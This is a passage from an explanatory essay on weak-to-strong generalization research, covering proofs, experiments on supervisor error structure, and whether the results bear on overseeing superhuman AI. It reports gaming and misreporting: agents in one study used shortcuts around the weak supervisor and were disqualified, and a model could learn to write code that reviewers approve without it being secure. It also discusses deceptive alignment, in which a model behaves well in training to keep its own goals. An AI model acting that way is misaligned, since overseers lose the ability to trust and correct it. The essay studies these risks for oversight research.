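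They consider concepts that are hard to learn because the answers have no simple linear or quadratic trend. Without pretraining, the student starts almost at a right angle to the correct direction. Adapting an earlier proof, they show that it then makes essentially no progress even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. A pretrained student starts closer, and weak labels can pull it closer still. Apart from a term that vanishes as the dimensions increase, its expected squared distance from the correct direction is at most

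*r* · *D*₀ + (1 − *r*) · *D*∞

*D*₀ is the student's largest squared starting distance allowed in the proof. *D*∞ is a floor that depends on the supervisor's bias and the size of the training steps. The weight *r* starts at 1 and shrinks during training, so the bound moves from *D*₀ toward *D*∞.

This theorem limits the student's distance from the truth but does not compare it with the supervisor's distance. The proof also covers only students that start very close to the correct direction, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for three example functions, although simulations suggest that starting within about 50 degrees can be enough.

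In one simulation, the supervisor's direction had a correlation of 0.5 with the correct one. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 did better than the supervisor, and one that started at 0.1 never caught up. The two successes are weaker support than they seem, because those students were closer to the correct direction than their supervisor even before training. A separate simulation is more convincing because its student started behind its supervisor and overtook it when the learning rate was right.

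For the real language models, Yao and colleagues compared two predictors of a weakly supervised student's accuracy, which were the accuracy of a linear probe with correct labels and the model's ordinary evaluation loss. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each predictor accounts for.

| Models and preference data | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
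| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe predicted better in three of the four cases. This is partly expected, since Yao and colleagues describe the students as linear layers on top of frozen models. The probe and the student therefore use the same activations in nearly the same way and differ mainly in their labels. The comparison also covers different stages of the same models on the same kind of task, so it does not show that probes can predict which of several tasks will suit weak supervision.

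In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), the strong model starts with vaguer knowledge. The true reward is a sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction. The strong model's prior knowledge narrows each direction to a small region of the space (a subspace) but doesn't identify it. A small, weak model that specializes in one task supervises the strong model. The strong model produces inputs that fall almost entirely in that task's subspace, and trains on a transformed version of the weak model's scores.

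Awano and Suzuki prove that if the region has *s* dimensions, the student finds the direction after about *s*^(3/2) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a region with 100 dimensions, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, however many dimensions the whole space has. This is a precise version of elicitation, because prior knowledge narrows the search to the region and the weak labels then identify the direction within it. The student also keeps what it knew about the other tasks.

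But the supervisor's error limits the accuracy that the proof guarantees on the supervised task, so the proof does not show the student becoming more accurate than its supervisor there. The student's only advantage over the supervisor is that it also retains its other knowledge, which PGR does not measure.

The only experiment is a simulation with two related tasks, 1,024 dimensions and regions of 128. The student's successful neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, while the neurons for the other task kept theirs at about 1. With ordinary finetuning on correct labels, the other task's neurons drifted to 0.8 alignment with the wrong task before the target task's neurons had finished learning. But ordinary finetuning drew its inputs from the whole space, so the difference reflects the choice of inputs as well as the source of the labels. Awano and Suzuki also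 analyze only the first layer of a two-layer network, so their results cover what features it learns but not how accurate its final scores are.

Yao and colleagues call pretraining essential for language models but acknowledge theoretical settings where students succeed without it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies one such setting, in which the weak supervisor is linear and can only guess on the hardest examples, while the strong student has a second layer and could in principle classify everything correctly. The student can improve on its supervisor if some examples contain both an easy clue and a hard one. The supervisor labels these examples correctly from the easy clue, and the student learns the hard clue from the same labels. Two of the chess models in *Transcendence* also surpassed their teachers without any pretraining. Prior knowledge is therefore not the only way for a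 student to surpass its supervisor, though it is probably the main one for language models.

### How well prior knowledge predicts the order of the tasks

The strong model's prior knowledge could explain the top and bottom of the 2023 ranking. The largest models could do many classification tasks from a short prompt, and students recovered most of the gap in classification. They recovered the least in reward modeling, where the gain from generative finetuning suggests that the models started with only a weak representation of what labelers prefer. The explanation also fits a training method's later failure to transfer to code, because the strong model's own answers were poor.

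This agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results. Burns and colleagues used their prompts and probes only on language datasets, so there is no common measure of how clearly the same models represented all three tasks.

Chess fits badly. Larger models solved more puzzles without any training on them, so they knew more, yet their PGR was lower.

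A narrower version of the claim fits the results better. PGR should depend on how much of the strong ceiling's lead over the weak supervisor comes from things the student already knows, not on how much the student knows in total. This would explain why PGR fell with model size in chess if larger models learned more that was new to them from the correct solutions used to train the ceiling, since weak labels could not elicit those gains.

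Even this version cannot explain why some chess students did worse after training on weak labels than with no training at all. It also cannot explain the result on distorted photographs, where the strong model's existing features were good enough for 52% accuracy but training on weak labels recovered almost none of that performance. In both cases, the student had useful knowledge, but training on the weak labels moved it away from using that knowledge.

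## Does success depend on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes?

A student's own knowledge is of little use if training teaches it the supervisor's mistakes. Over many examples, the student can average out random errors because nothing in the questions predicts them, but it can learn systematic errors, which follow a pattern, along with the task.

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. The errors may be random, or they may be on the 20 longest questions. The table shows how many labels would match each of two rules a student might learn.

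| Wrong labels | Always answer correctly | Answer correctly, but reverse the answer on the 20 longest questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 80 | about 68 |
| The 20 longest questions | 80 | 100 |

If the errors are random, the correct rule fits the labels better than the flawed one, so with enough examples the student could score close to 100% on new questions. If the errors are on the longest questions, the flawed rule fits every label, and a student that learns it will score 80%, the same as its supervisor. With a strong ceiling of 100%, PGR is close to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, although both supervisors are equally accurate.

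### Equal error rates, different results

Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ by training linear classifiers on the fixed activations of a mid-sized model, giving the supervisor only some of these features and the student all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any prediction the supervisor made, and it improved little on the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched the supervisor's, students became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it removed the random errors but not the systematic ones.

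They also created several sets of labels for their language datasets, all with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. Some sets had the wrong labels on random examples. Others had them on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident or most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when the errors were on the longest prompts, they began copying the mistakes much sooner than they did with a real supervisor.

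Random errors are not always easier to learn from. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, trained small image classifiers on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, and on labels that were wrong equally often but at random. BiomedCLIP's labels produced worse classifiers than the randomly wrong labels did for tissue slides (by 0.09 to 0.11 in AUC) and skin images (by 0.08 to 0.20), but better ones for chest X-rays (by 0.03 to 0.04).

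On the X-rays, BiomedCLIP mainly distinguished normal images from abnormal ones, and the researchers used that one judgment as the label for many different diseases. Such a label is often wrong about a particular disease but still indicates that the image is abnormal, whereas random label flips would obscure that information. This shows that a systematic error can contain useful information, although it is only an analogy for weak supervision because BiomedCLIP is larger than the classifiers it trained.

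### How students come to copy their supervisors

A student that overfits to a weak supervisor gets better at predicting the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones, even on new examples. EleutherAI points out that this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Overfitting to the supervisor can happen before the student has seen any example twice, as it did in the 2023 reward modeling experiments when the gap between the models was large. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising until the end of training.

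Burns and colleagues measured copying by how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on test examples. Under naive finetuning, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 80% of the examples and the student agrees with it on 88%, they share a wrong answer on at least 8%.

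Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often in classification, chess and reward modeling. In classification, agreement fell most on examples that the supervisor got wrong. The confidence loss lowered agreement further, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the cases where this loss worked best, students matched the ground truth more often than they matched their supervisors.

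Adding random noise to the weak labels made them harder to imitate, and students reproduced them less closely, especially early in training. But the students did not end up more accurate.

### What if the student can predict the supervisor perfectly?

To make copying as easy as possible, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt and asked for the model's opinion. The student could then match its training labels by repeating the answer in the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several datasets, but the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

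The added sentence did not remove any of the student's knowledge of the tasks, so its improvement over the supervisor also depends on how hard the supervisor's answers are to predict.

Future models may predict human judgments very well, because models learn a great deal from human writing about how people think. The 2023 students had little reason to learn how a small language model makes mistakes. Suppose the people who review a model's code regularly overlook one kind of security flaw. A model that can predict their verdicts could learn to write code they will approve rather than secure code, because that fits their labels better. Burns and colleagues call this problem "imitation saliency" and warn that it may make their results too optimistic. Their finding that larger students copy fewer errors may not hold when the supervisors are people.

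The test exaggerates the problem, since a future model would have to infer a reviewer's judgment rather than read it in the prompt. But it shows that a training method that works well when the supervisor is hard to predict can fail almost completely when the supervisor is easy to copy.

### The misfit inequality

For one simple setting, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove an exact link between disagreement and improvement. The models predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, and error means the average squared difference from the true value. The result is

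student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student copies the supervisor perfectly, the misfit is 0 and the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point and measures error as squared distance. The student can reach only the points in a certain region, and training moves it to the point in that region closest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that the region contains the truth and is convex, meaning that it includes the straight line between any two of its points. The lines from the trained student to the truth and to the supervisor then form an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality follows from a version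 of Pythagoras's theorem.

The inequality can fail if the student cannot represent the true function, if the set of functions it can learn is not convex, or if it has too little data to find the function in that set closest to the supervisor's. Training only a final linear layer satisfies the convexity condition, but finetuning a whole network generally does not. Charikar and colleagues prove a looser version, with extra error terms, for students that can only approximate the true function and have limited data.

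Those terms can be large. Experiments covered three molecular properties, with eight supervisors for each. In all 24 cases, the student's average error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. This difference was sometimes negative, which a squared error cannot be. Choosing the student with the lowest difference still picked the most accurate one for two of the three properties.

Disagreement can also mean the student is getting worse. When the researchers swapped the two models, so that the student had the poorer representation, its error rose by about the amount of the misfit.

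In classification, it also matters whether the student's disagreements with the supervisor correct mistakes or introduce them. If a supervisor is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and the student disagrees with it on 5%, the student's error rate is 15% if every disagreement corrects a mistake and 25% if every one introduces a mistake. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to classification, but for cross-entropy loss rather than the number of wrong answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticizes this line of work for often assuming that the student can represent the truth, without explaining why a larger student is usually needed.

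### Which errors does the student inherit?

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, replace the inequality with an exact formula for certain linear students. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second, so

student's error = inherited error + the error it would have with correct labels

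In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression and, like Xue and colleagues, finds that features the supervisor cannot represent also limit the student.

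Developers may not be able to tell from the weak labels alone which errors the student will inherit. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different true answers. Training on one supervisor's labels raises the error by 1 in the first situation and lowers it by 3 in the second. Developers could not tell the two situations apart with any amount of unlabeled data, so they would need at least some correct labels to know whether weak supervision had helped.

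### Do models with different errors teach each other more?

A supervisor and student with the same weaknesses have little to correct in each other. Goel and colleagues measured this similarity from how often two models agree, adjusted for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% of them, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

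Before any weak-to-strong training, they measured the similarity between supervisor and student for every model pair and task in their classification replication. This similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with the accuracy the student later gained, so students gained more from supervisors whose errors differed from theirs. Much of this correlation was due to differences in accuracy, because a supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student will disagree with it more, and the student can also gain more from it. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

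These gains are measured from the student's starting accuracy, not the supervisor's, so they are not direct evidence about PGR. Goel and colleagues also could not change two models' similarity while keeping their abilities the same, which they would need to do to show that similarity affects the gain.

Similarity also biases models that grade other models. In the same study, Qwen2.5 72B graded written answers without seeing the correct ones. It accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). All nine judges favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If such a judge supplied the rewards in reinforcement learning, it could reward mistakes it shares with the policy.

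Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is consistent with the finding that larger students agree less with weak supervisors, because the study compared models of roughly equal capability. It suggests that using several capable models as supervisors may catch fewer errors than you would expect from their number.

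### Errors caused by misleading patterns

Photographs of cows often show pasture, and photographs of camels often show desert. A classifier can therefore learn to recognize the background instead of the animal, and it will then make most of its mistakes on pictures with unusual backgrounds. Researchers call the link between animal and background a spurious correlation.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, compared the share of minority examples in the supervisor's training data with the share in the data it labels. In their mathematical model, a student with enough weak labels always outperforms its supervisor if the two shares are equal. If they differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear no matter how many labels the student receives. This can happen with shares of 40% and 10%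 if the minority and majority examples look different enough.

The researchers then tested supervisor-student pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models on four image datasets. As the share of minority examples in the students' data rose, students gained more if their supervisor had trained on balanced data, but less if it had trained on data with at most 5% minority examples. The second result is surprising because balancing the data is a common remedy for spurious correlations. A likely reason is that a biased supervisor mislabels many of the added minority examples, all in the same way.

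To fix this, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the labels less severely. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and imbalance. Both parts of the method contributed. Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from the same loss alone, though they tested it on different tasks.

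### Removing the wrong labels

If the supervisor's mistakes hold a student back, removing them should help. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this on five sets of multiple-choice questions with the same kind of filter they used for chess. They trained the filter on correct answers to a separate set of questions. The supervisor, OLMo2 1B, scored 43.1%, and the table shows the accuracy of its student, OLMo2 13B.

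| Labels used to train the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Random selection of weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels the supervisor was most confident about | 75.1% |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agreed | 76.7% |
| Weak labels chosen by the filter | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

Training on randomly selected weak labels improved the student by less than one point out of a possible 7.4, while training on filtered labels produced almost the full gain. The PGR for the random selection is still 83%, because the student already performed much better than its supervisor before training.

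Selecting confident labels hardly helped, which would make sense if the supervisor was confident about many of its systematic mistakes. Burns and colleagues also found that this helped only when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. Selecting labels on which two supervisors agree cannot remove the errors they share, and for the largest Qwen3 student it did slightly worse than random selection.

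As in chess, some of the benefit may come from the choice of questions. The filter also needs correct answers to similar questions. EleutherAI tried filtering without such answers, by dropping labels that strongly disagreed with a probe of the student's activations, and got worse results than with ordinary weak-to-strong training.

### Does error structure explain the differences between tasks?

The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes clearly affects how well a student learns, but it doesn't explain as well why results differed between classification, chess and reward modeling in 2023. Stopping training at the student's best point helped less in reward modeling, where PGR was lowest, than in classification. It should have helped most in reward modeling if overfitting to the supervisor were the main cause of the differences. However, a student may copy some of the supervisor's errors before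 reaching its best point, so this comparison does not rule out systematic errors as a cause.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors in all three tasks, even in chess, where they recovered less of the gap, so agreement does not distinguish the tasks either.

Systematic errors, such as repeated blunders in chess or a weak reward model's preference for longer replies, could still account for part of the difference. Researchers could measure their effect by replacing the supervisor's mistakes in each task with random ones, keeping the error rate and the models the same. If PGR in reward modeling then rose to the level of classification, the pattern of errors would be the main cause. If it stayed near 10%, something else would have to explain the difference, such as how well the student represents what labelers prefer. Burns and colleagues made this comparison only on language classification,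 and nobody appears to have made it across all three tasks.

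## Which of these tasks most resembles overseeing superhuman AI?

Reinforcement learning against a learned reward comes closest, because developers would probably use human judgments of a superhuman model's work to train it further. But even those experiments differ from superhuman oversight, because the researchers had correct answers, or at least a better judge, that they could use to detect when training had gone wrong.

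The table compares each setting with superhuman oversight on five features. The first four affect how well weak supervision is likely to work, and the last affects whether anyone could tell how well it worked.

| Setting | Does the strong model already know the task from human data? | Can it easily predict its supervisor's errors? | Is the output a choice or open-ended? | Does training search for the supervisor's mistakes? | Can anyone check the answer? |
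|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Mostly, for the largest models | Only partly | Choice | No | Yes |
| Chess puzzles | Partly, from games between good players | Only partly | Open-ended | No | Yes, with a chess engine |
| Reward modeling | Probably only vaguely | Only partly | Choice | No | Only against labelers' choices, which vary |
| Judging mathematics and code | Better for mathematics than for code | Not measured | Choice | No | Yes, with known answers or tests |
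| Reinforcement learning against a learned reward | Depends on the task | It can find them by trial and error | Open-ended | Yes | Yes, in the experiments |
| Superhuman oversight | In part (conjecture) | Probably (conjecture) | Open-ended work, but the verdict can be a choice | Yes, if the judgments supply rewards | Sometimes, but not in the hardest cases |

### Why oversight gets these entries

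A superhuman model will probably have read a great deal about honesty, safe code and following instructions, so it should know how people apply these ideas to ordinary cases. But no human text shows how to apply them to work that no person understands, so the model would have to extend them itself. Burns and colleagues assume that it will have a concept such as honesty, extended in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does, and that this concept will be natural enough to the model for weak labels to elicit it. They say both assumptions still need testing.

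Such a model would probably also predict its supervisors' errors well, because it has learned from so much human writing. The Maia chess networks can already predict the moves of players at particular levels, and weak players' moves include many mistakes. Reviewers of complex code may be harder to predict, since some of their slips come from tiredness or haste, but blind spots that many of them share would follow a pattern. Nobody yet knows how well a superhuman model would predict those blind spots.

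The AI's work would be open-ended, such as a large program or a research plan, but supervisors could ask yes-or-no questions about it. Burns and colleagues suggest four: whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether the model followed an instruction, and whether some code has a serious vulnerability or a backdoor (a hidden way in). This entry involves little conjecture because developers choose the questions. The short answers make these judgments look more like the classification tasks than they are, because deciding whether a million lines of code contain a backdoor is much harder than deciding which gas plants take in.

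Whether training selects for the supervisor's mistakes depends on how developers use its judgments. If a weakly supervised classifier supplies the rewards, overoptimization is a risk. Burns and colleagues also describe a more modest use, in which people consult the classifier as an "oracle" and developers don't train a model against it. This removes most of that selection, but developers who keep revising a model until the oracle rates it well may still select for the oracle's mistakes.

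People could check some superhuman work. A program can verify a formal mathematical proof, and anyone can compare a forecast with what happens. It is much harder to confirm that code has no hidden flaw or that a research plan is safe. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that this difficulty in checking work is what makes overseeing smarter systems hard. People can fix a problem and try again when they can read a record of a model's behavior and see what went wrong, but they lose this ability once the work is too complex or its flaws too subtle.

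Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that model behavior was not yet beyond human understanding, although records of it were sometimes so long that reviewers benefited from AI help. Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2023 study and the April 2026 one, similarly described alignment in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* as still "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, good results on today's models may reveal little about models after that shift.

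The mathematics and code tasks in the April 2026 study were much easier to check. According to Anthropic, one AI agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. On code, an agent ran the programs against tests and read off the results. Neither approach needed the weak supervisor, and the researchers disqualified both. When people oversee superhuman AI, a shortcut that gave the right answer would be welcome, but the hardest cases may not have one.

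All of these tasks differ from overseeing superhuman AI in that a small model is weaker than a large one at nearly everything, while a human supervisor may still judge some things better than a superhuman model can, such as what the human wants.

### The case that the results are encouraging

Burns and colleagues call their results "highly encouraging", mainly because the supervisor may only have to elicit what the model already knows. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should also have some idea whether the code does what the user asked.

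Weak supervision would be valuable even if it worked on only a few questions. Developers could use a reliable classifier for dangerous code to screen another model's output, even if they had no general way to supervise that model. With a reliable reward model, they could also train other models. Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervision could eventually produce superhuman versions of both.

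Their plan also limits how capable a system people would have to supervise directly. Developers would first align one model well enough for it to do alignment research safely. They would test it by trying to provoke bad behavior and by examining its internal workings, then have it work out how to align much smarter models. Burns and colleagues assume that the first model able to do this will be only moderately superhuman, for example with a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Their experiments covered seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The comparison is reassuring only if human ability corresponds to some point on that scale, and nobody knows how to place it there.

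*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also describes the approach as attractive for both capability and safety, because developers would no longer depend on human supervision alone if weak systems could reliably train stronger ones. Anthropic hopes that methods that work across many subjects could train AI researchers to judge "fuzzier" work, such as how well a model plans a research project. Alignment research involves a lot of this work, which a program cannot easily score.

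### The case that success is greatest where the analogy is weakest

Much of the opposing case comes from Burns and colleagues themselves. In their 2023 experiments, weak supervision worked best on classification. The largest models already knew most of those tasks from human writing, had little reason to have learned how small models make mistakes, and did not train against the supervisor's judgments. All three advantages may be missing when humans oversee superhuman AI. Reward modeling, which is closer to how developers align their products, had the worst results. On this view, the classification scores were high mostly because the test was easy.

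The ranking of the three tasks is fairly weak evidence about which one most resembles overseeing superhuman AI. Weak supervision worked less well in chess than in classification, even though an engine can check chess answers. Later experiments on preference data, using other models and methods, recovered much more of the performance gap between weak and strong models, so the low score for reward modeling in 2023 was not due to the task alone.

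Experiments that changed one feature at a time are more informative. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, which made its errors trivial to predict, nearly all of the improvement disappeared. Training against a learned reward has repeatedly raised true quality at first and then lowered it. Removing human demonstrations of the task did less damage, as image models that had learned without labels still recovered about half of the gap. So far, predictable errors and search look like more serious obstacles than unfamiliar tasks, but the evidence on unfamiliar tasks is thin.

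Anyone who hopes to elicit a model's knowledge also has to assume that the model isn't hiding it. Burns and colleagues assume that purely pretrained models will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals, so they will have no reason to deceive their developers. Hubinger's estimates partly support this. In early 2024, he gave a 5% to 10% chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment, and by November 2025 he had lowered this to between 1% and 5%. He worries more about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, because it could produce a model that behaves well during training in order to keep its own goals. In 2024 he gave that a 20% to 25% chance of being catastrophic, and in 2025 he still considered it the most concerning possibility. Before such training began, weak supervision of the pretrained model would have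 to work, and the resulting model would have to remain trustworthy.

Burns and colleagues reply that imperfect comparisons can still be useful if researchers keep improving them. Earlier work on the problem was either largely theoretical or had people supervise models less capable than themselves. In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor is less capable than its student, and researchers can run them on any task with known answers. Burns and colleagues recommend listing every assumption that might fail with future models, then changing each one to see whether the results hold. They treat usefulness today as a check on whether the research is on track. For instance, if GPT-3-level supervision could align GPT-4, that would save human labor. But they warn against choosing methods for their immediate usefulness if those methods are unlikely to work on superhuman models.

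This is a good defense of the research program, but it gives weaker support for using the 80% result as a forecast, because the score usually fell when experiments made the setup more realistic.

### Helping the supervisor as well as the student

Some of the skeptics' concerns apply only to unaided supervisors. Scalable oversight methods help a supervisor judge work they couldn't judge alone, for example by having one model criticize another's answer or break a large question into smaller ones. In debate, another such method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Burns and colleagues consider these methods complementary to weak-to-strong training. Scalable oversight improves the labels, and weak-to-strong training is then meant to keep the student from copying the remaining errors.

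Suppose an unaided supervisor scores 60% and the strong ceiling is 90%. With a PGR of 0.5, the student reaches 75%. If debate raises the supervisor to 70% and the PGR stays at 0.5, the student reaches 80%. But debate might mainly remove careless slips and leave the mistakes that a persuasive debater can exploit. The remaining errors would then be more systematic and easier for the student to learn. If the PGR fell to 0.2, the student would reach only 74%, slightly less than without debate. Debate could therefore improve the supervisor but make the student worse, so researchers need to test debate and weak supervision together.

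Wen and colleagues tested one such combination, the critique-writing method among their hand-tuned baselines, and it closed less than half of the gap on chat preferences. Kenton and colleagues had more success using a critic during reinforcement learning, where it reduced reward hacking. These experiments differ too much to show when the combination works.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debate on code and logic problems and found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made almost no difference to label quality in most of the reported comparisons. The study recommends two checks before using debate to supply rewards for a new kind of task. The critic should be better than the judge at telling good answers from bad ones, and the judge should use the criticism to verify the answer instead of taking the critic's word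 for it. For example, the judge can test a specific input on which the critic says a program fails, but if the critic merely asserts that the program is wrong, the judge has to trust it, which brings back the original problem.

### Choosing a method without correct answers

Even if some combination of methods would work, developers would have to identify it. Researchers normally compare methods before the final test on a validation set, a collection of examples with correct answers. Developers overseeing superhuman AI would not have such a set for the questions that matter most.

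In their 2023 study, Burns and colleagues needed correct answers both to calculate the final scores and to find out which method suited which task. Without those answers, a developer could easily have picked the wrong method. The headline results therefore show what the methods can achieve when researchers know which one to use.

Wen and colleagues' agents had unlimited scoring, so they relied on correct answers even more. Testing on held-out mathematics and code tasks was a real improvement, but those tasks have correct answers too. If nobody had been able to check the code task, the method that improved results on mathematics but worsened them on code would have given developers false confidence.

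EleutherAI concludes that weak-to-strong generalization is not a complete solution to scalable oversight. Even when a model generalizes as its developers hoped, they need something more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm it. One option is to pay experts to examine a small sample of the model's answers carefully. Suppose they correctly judge 200 answers, and the model is right 90% of the time. Its measured accuracy will usually be within about four percentage points of its true accuracy, which is good enough to catch a method that makes the model much worse. But a dangerous flaw that appears in one answer in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. For some superhuman work, even experts with plenty of time might miss the flaw.

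Developers could also look for signs of success that don't require correct answers. Burns and colleagues propose three: the student should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, answer related questions consistently, and need only small changes to elicit the right concept. Each can mislead. For example, a student can be consistently wrong, and developers can't tell whether a disagreement is justified unless they know the answer. As described above, Li and Cai proved that in some cases no amount of unlabeled data can reveal whether weak supervision helped.

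Hubinger suggests testing methods on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can measure whether a method detects or removes it. He also hopes that examining a model's internal workings will remain useful as behavior becomes harder to judge, since a more capable model may be better at behaving well in a test without being better at avoiding thoughts about the test. Both approaches could provide evidence about a method before anyone applies it to a model they cannot check. But the first depends on artificial flaws resembling natural ones, and the second depends on researchers being able to read the relevant thoughts.

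Handing the oversight problem to automated researchers does not avoid it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* cites a 2026 argument by Bowkis and colleagues that such researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment may let their errors through. The study used problems with public benchmarks partly for this reason. Anthropic suggests using weak supervision to train an AI to judge research whose quality is hard to measure, but developers would first need another way to know that its judgments were good.

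### What happens when the supervisors are people?

Burns and colleagues proposed testing their analogy directly by having third-graders, who are about eight years old, supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Training a strong model on children's answers would be informative because researchers could ask the children questions that adults can answer, which would still let the researchers calculate PGR. They could also measure whether the strong model copies the children's mistakes more closely than it copies a small model's. If PGR stayed high, that would remove one of the main reasons to doubt the 2023 results. But researchers would learn little about knowledge that no human has, because the strong model would have already read many correct answers by adults.

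Two of the chess models in *Transcendence* surpassed the people they learned from, probably by averaging out individual mistakes. Averaging would not correct a blind spot shared by all the people supervising a superhuman model.

Researchers could also train a strong model on the crowd workers' preferences in MultiPref and score it against the experts', but the experts disagreed with each other too often to be a good standard.

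Most research with human supervisors studies how to improve their judgment. It usually uses "sandwiching", in which the supervisor knows less than the AI about a subject and experts know enough to check the result. The aim, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, is to see whether a method such as debate can help a non-expert with an AI perform as well as an expert. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI answered questions better than either the people or the AI did alone, but adds that other researchers found that the benefit of such teams depends heavily on the task. These experiments measure the quality of assisted human judgments. To test weak-to-strong generalization as well, researchers would have to train a strong model on those judgments and see whether the model's own judgments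 were better.

Other studies sort questions by the human skill they require, but don't use people as weak supervisors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) defines hard data by people's ability to label it correctly. One of its measures is the level of education a person would typically need to answer a question. One set of science, mathematics and computing questions contains 1,143 at high school level and 603 at college level. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. The models get problems, solutions and answers for the three easier levels but only the problems for the two harder ones. The study compares models that write solutions with models that evaluate them, to see whether a model that evaluates solutions to easy problems well could help another model solve hard ones.

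This design fits a supervisor who knows their limits and labels only what they can judge. It leaves out the mistakes people make when they wrongly believe they understand a task. In superhuman oversight, a reviewer might approve a flawed program without realizing it belonged in the hard category, and the model would then train on that approval as if it were correct.
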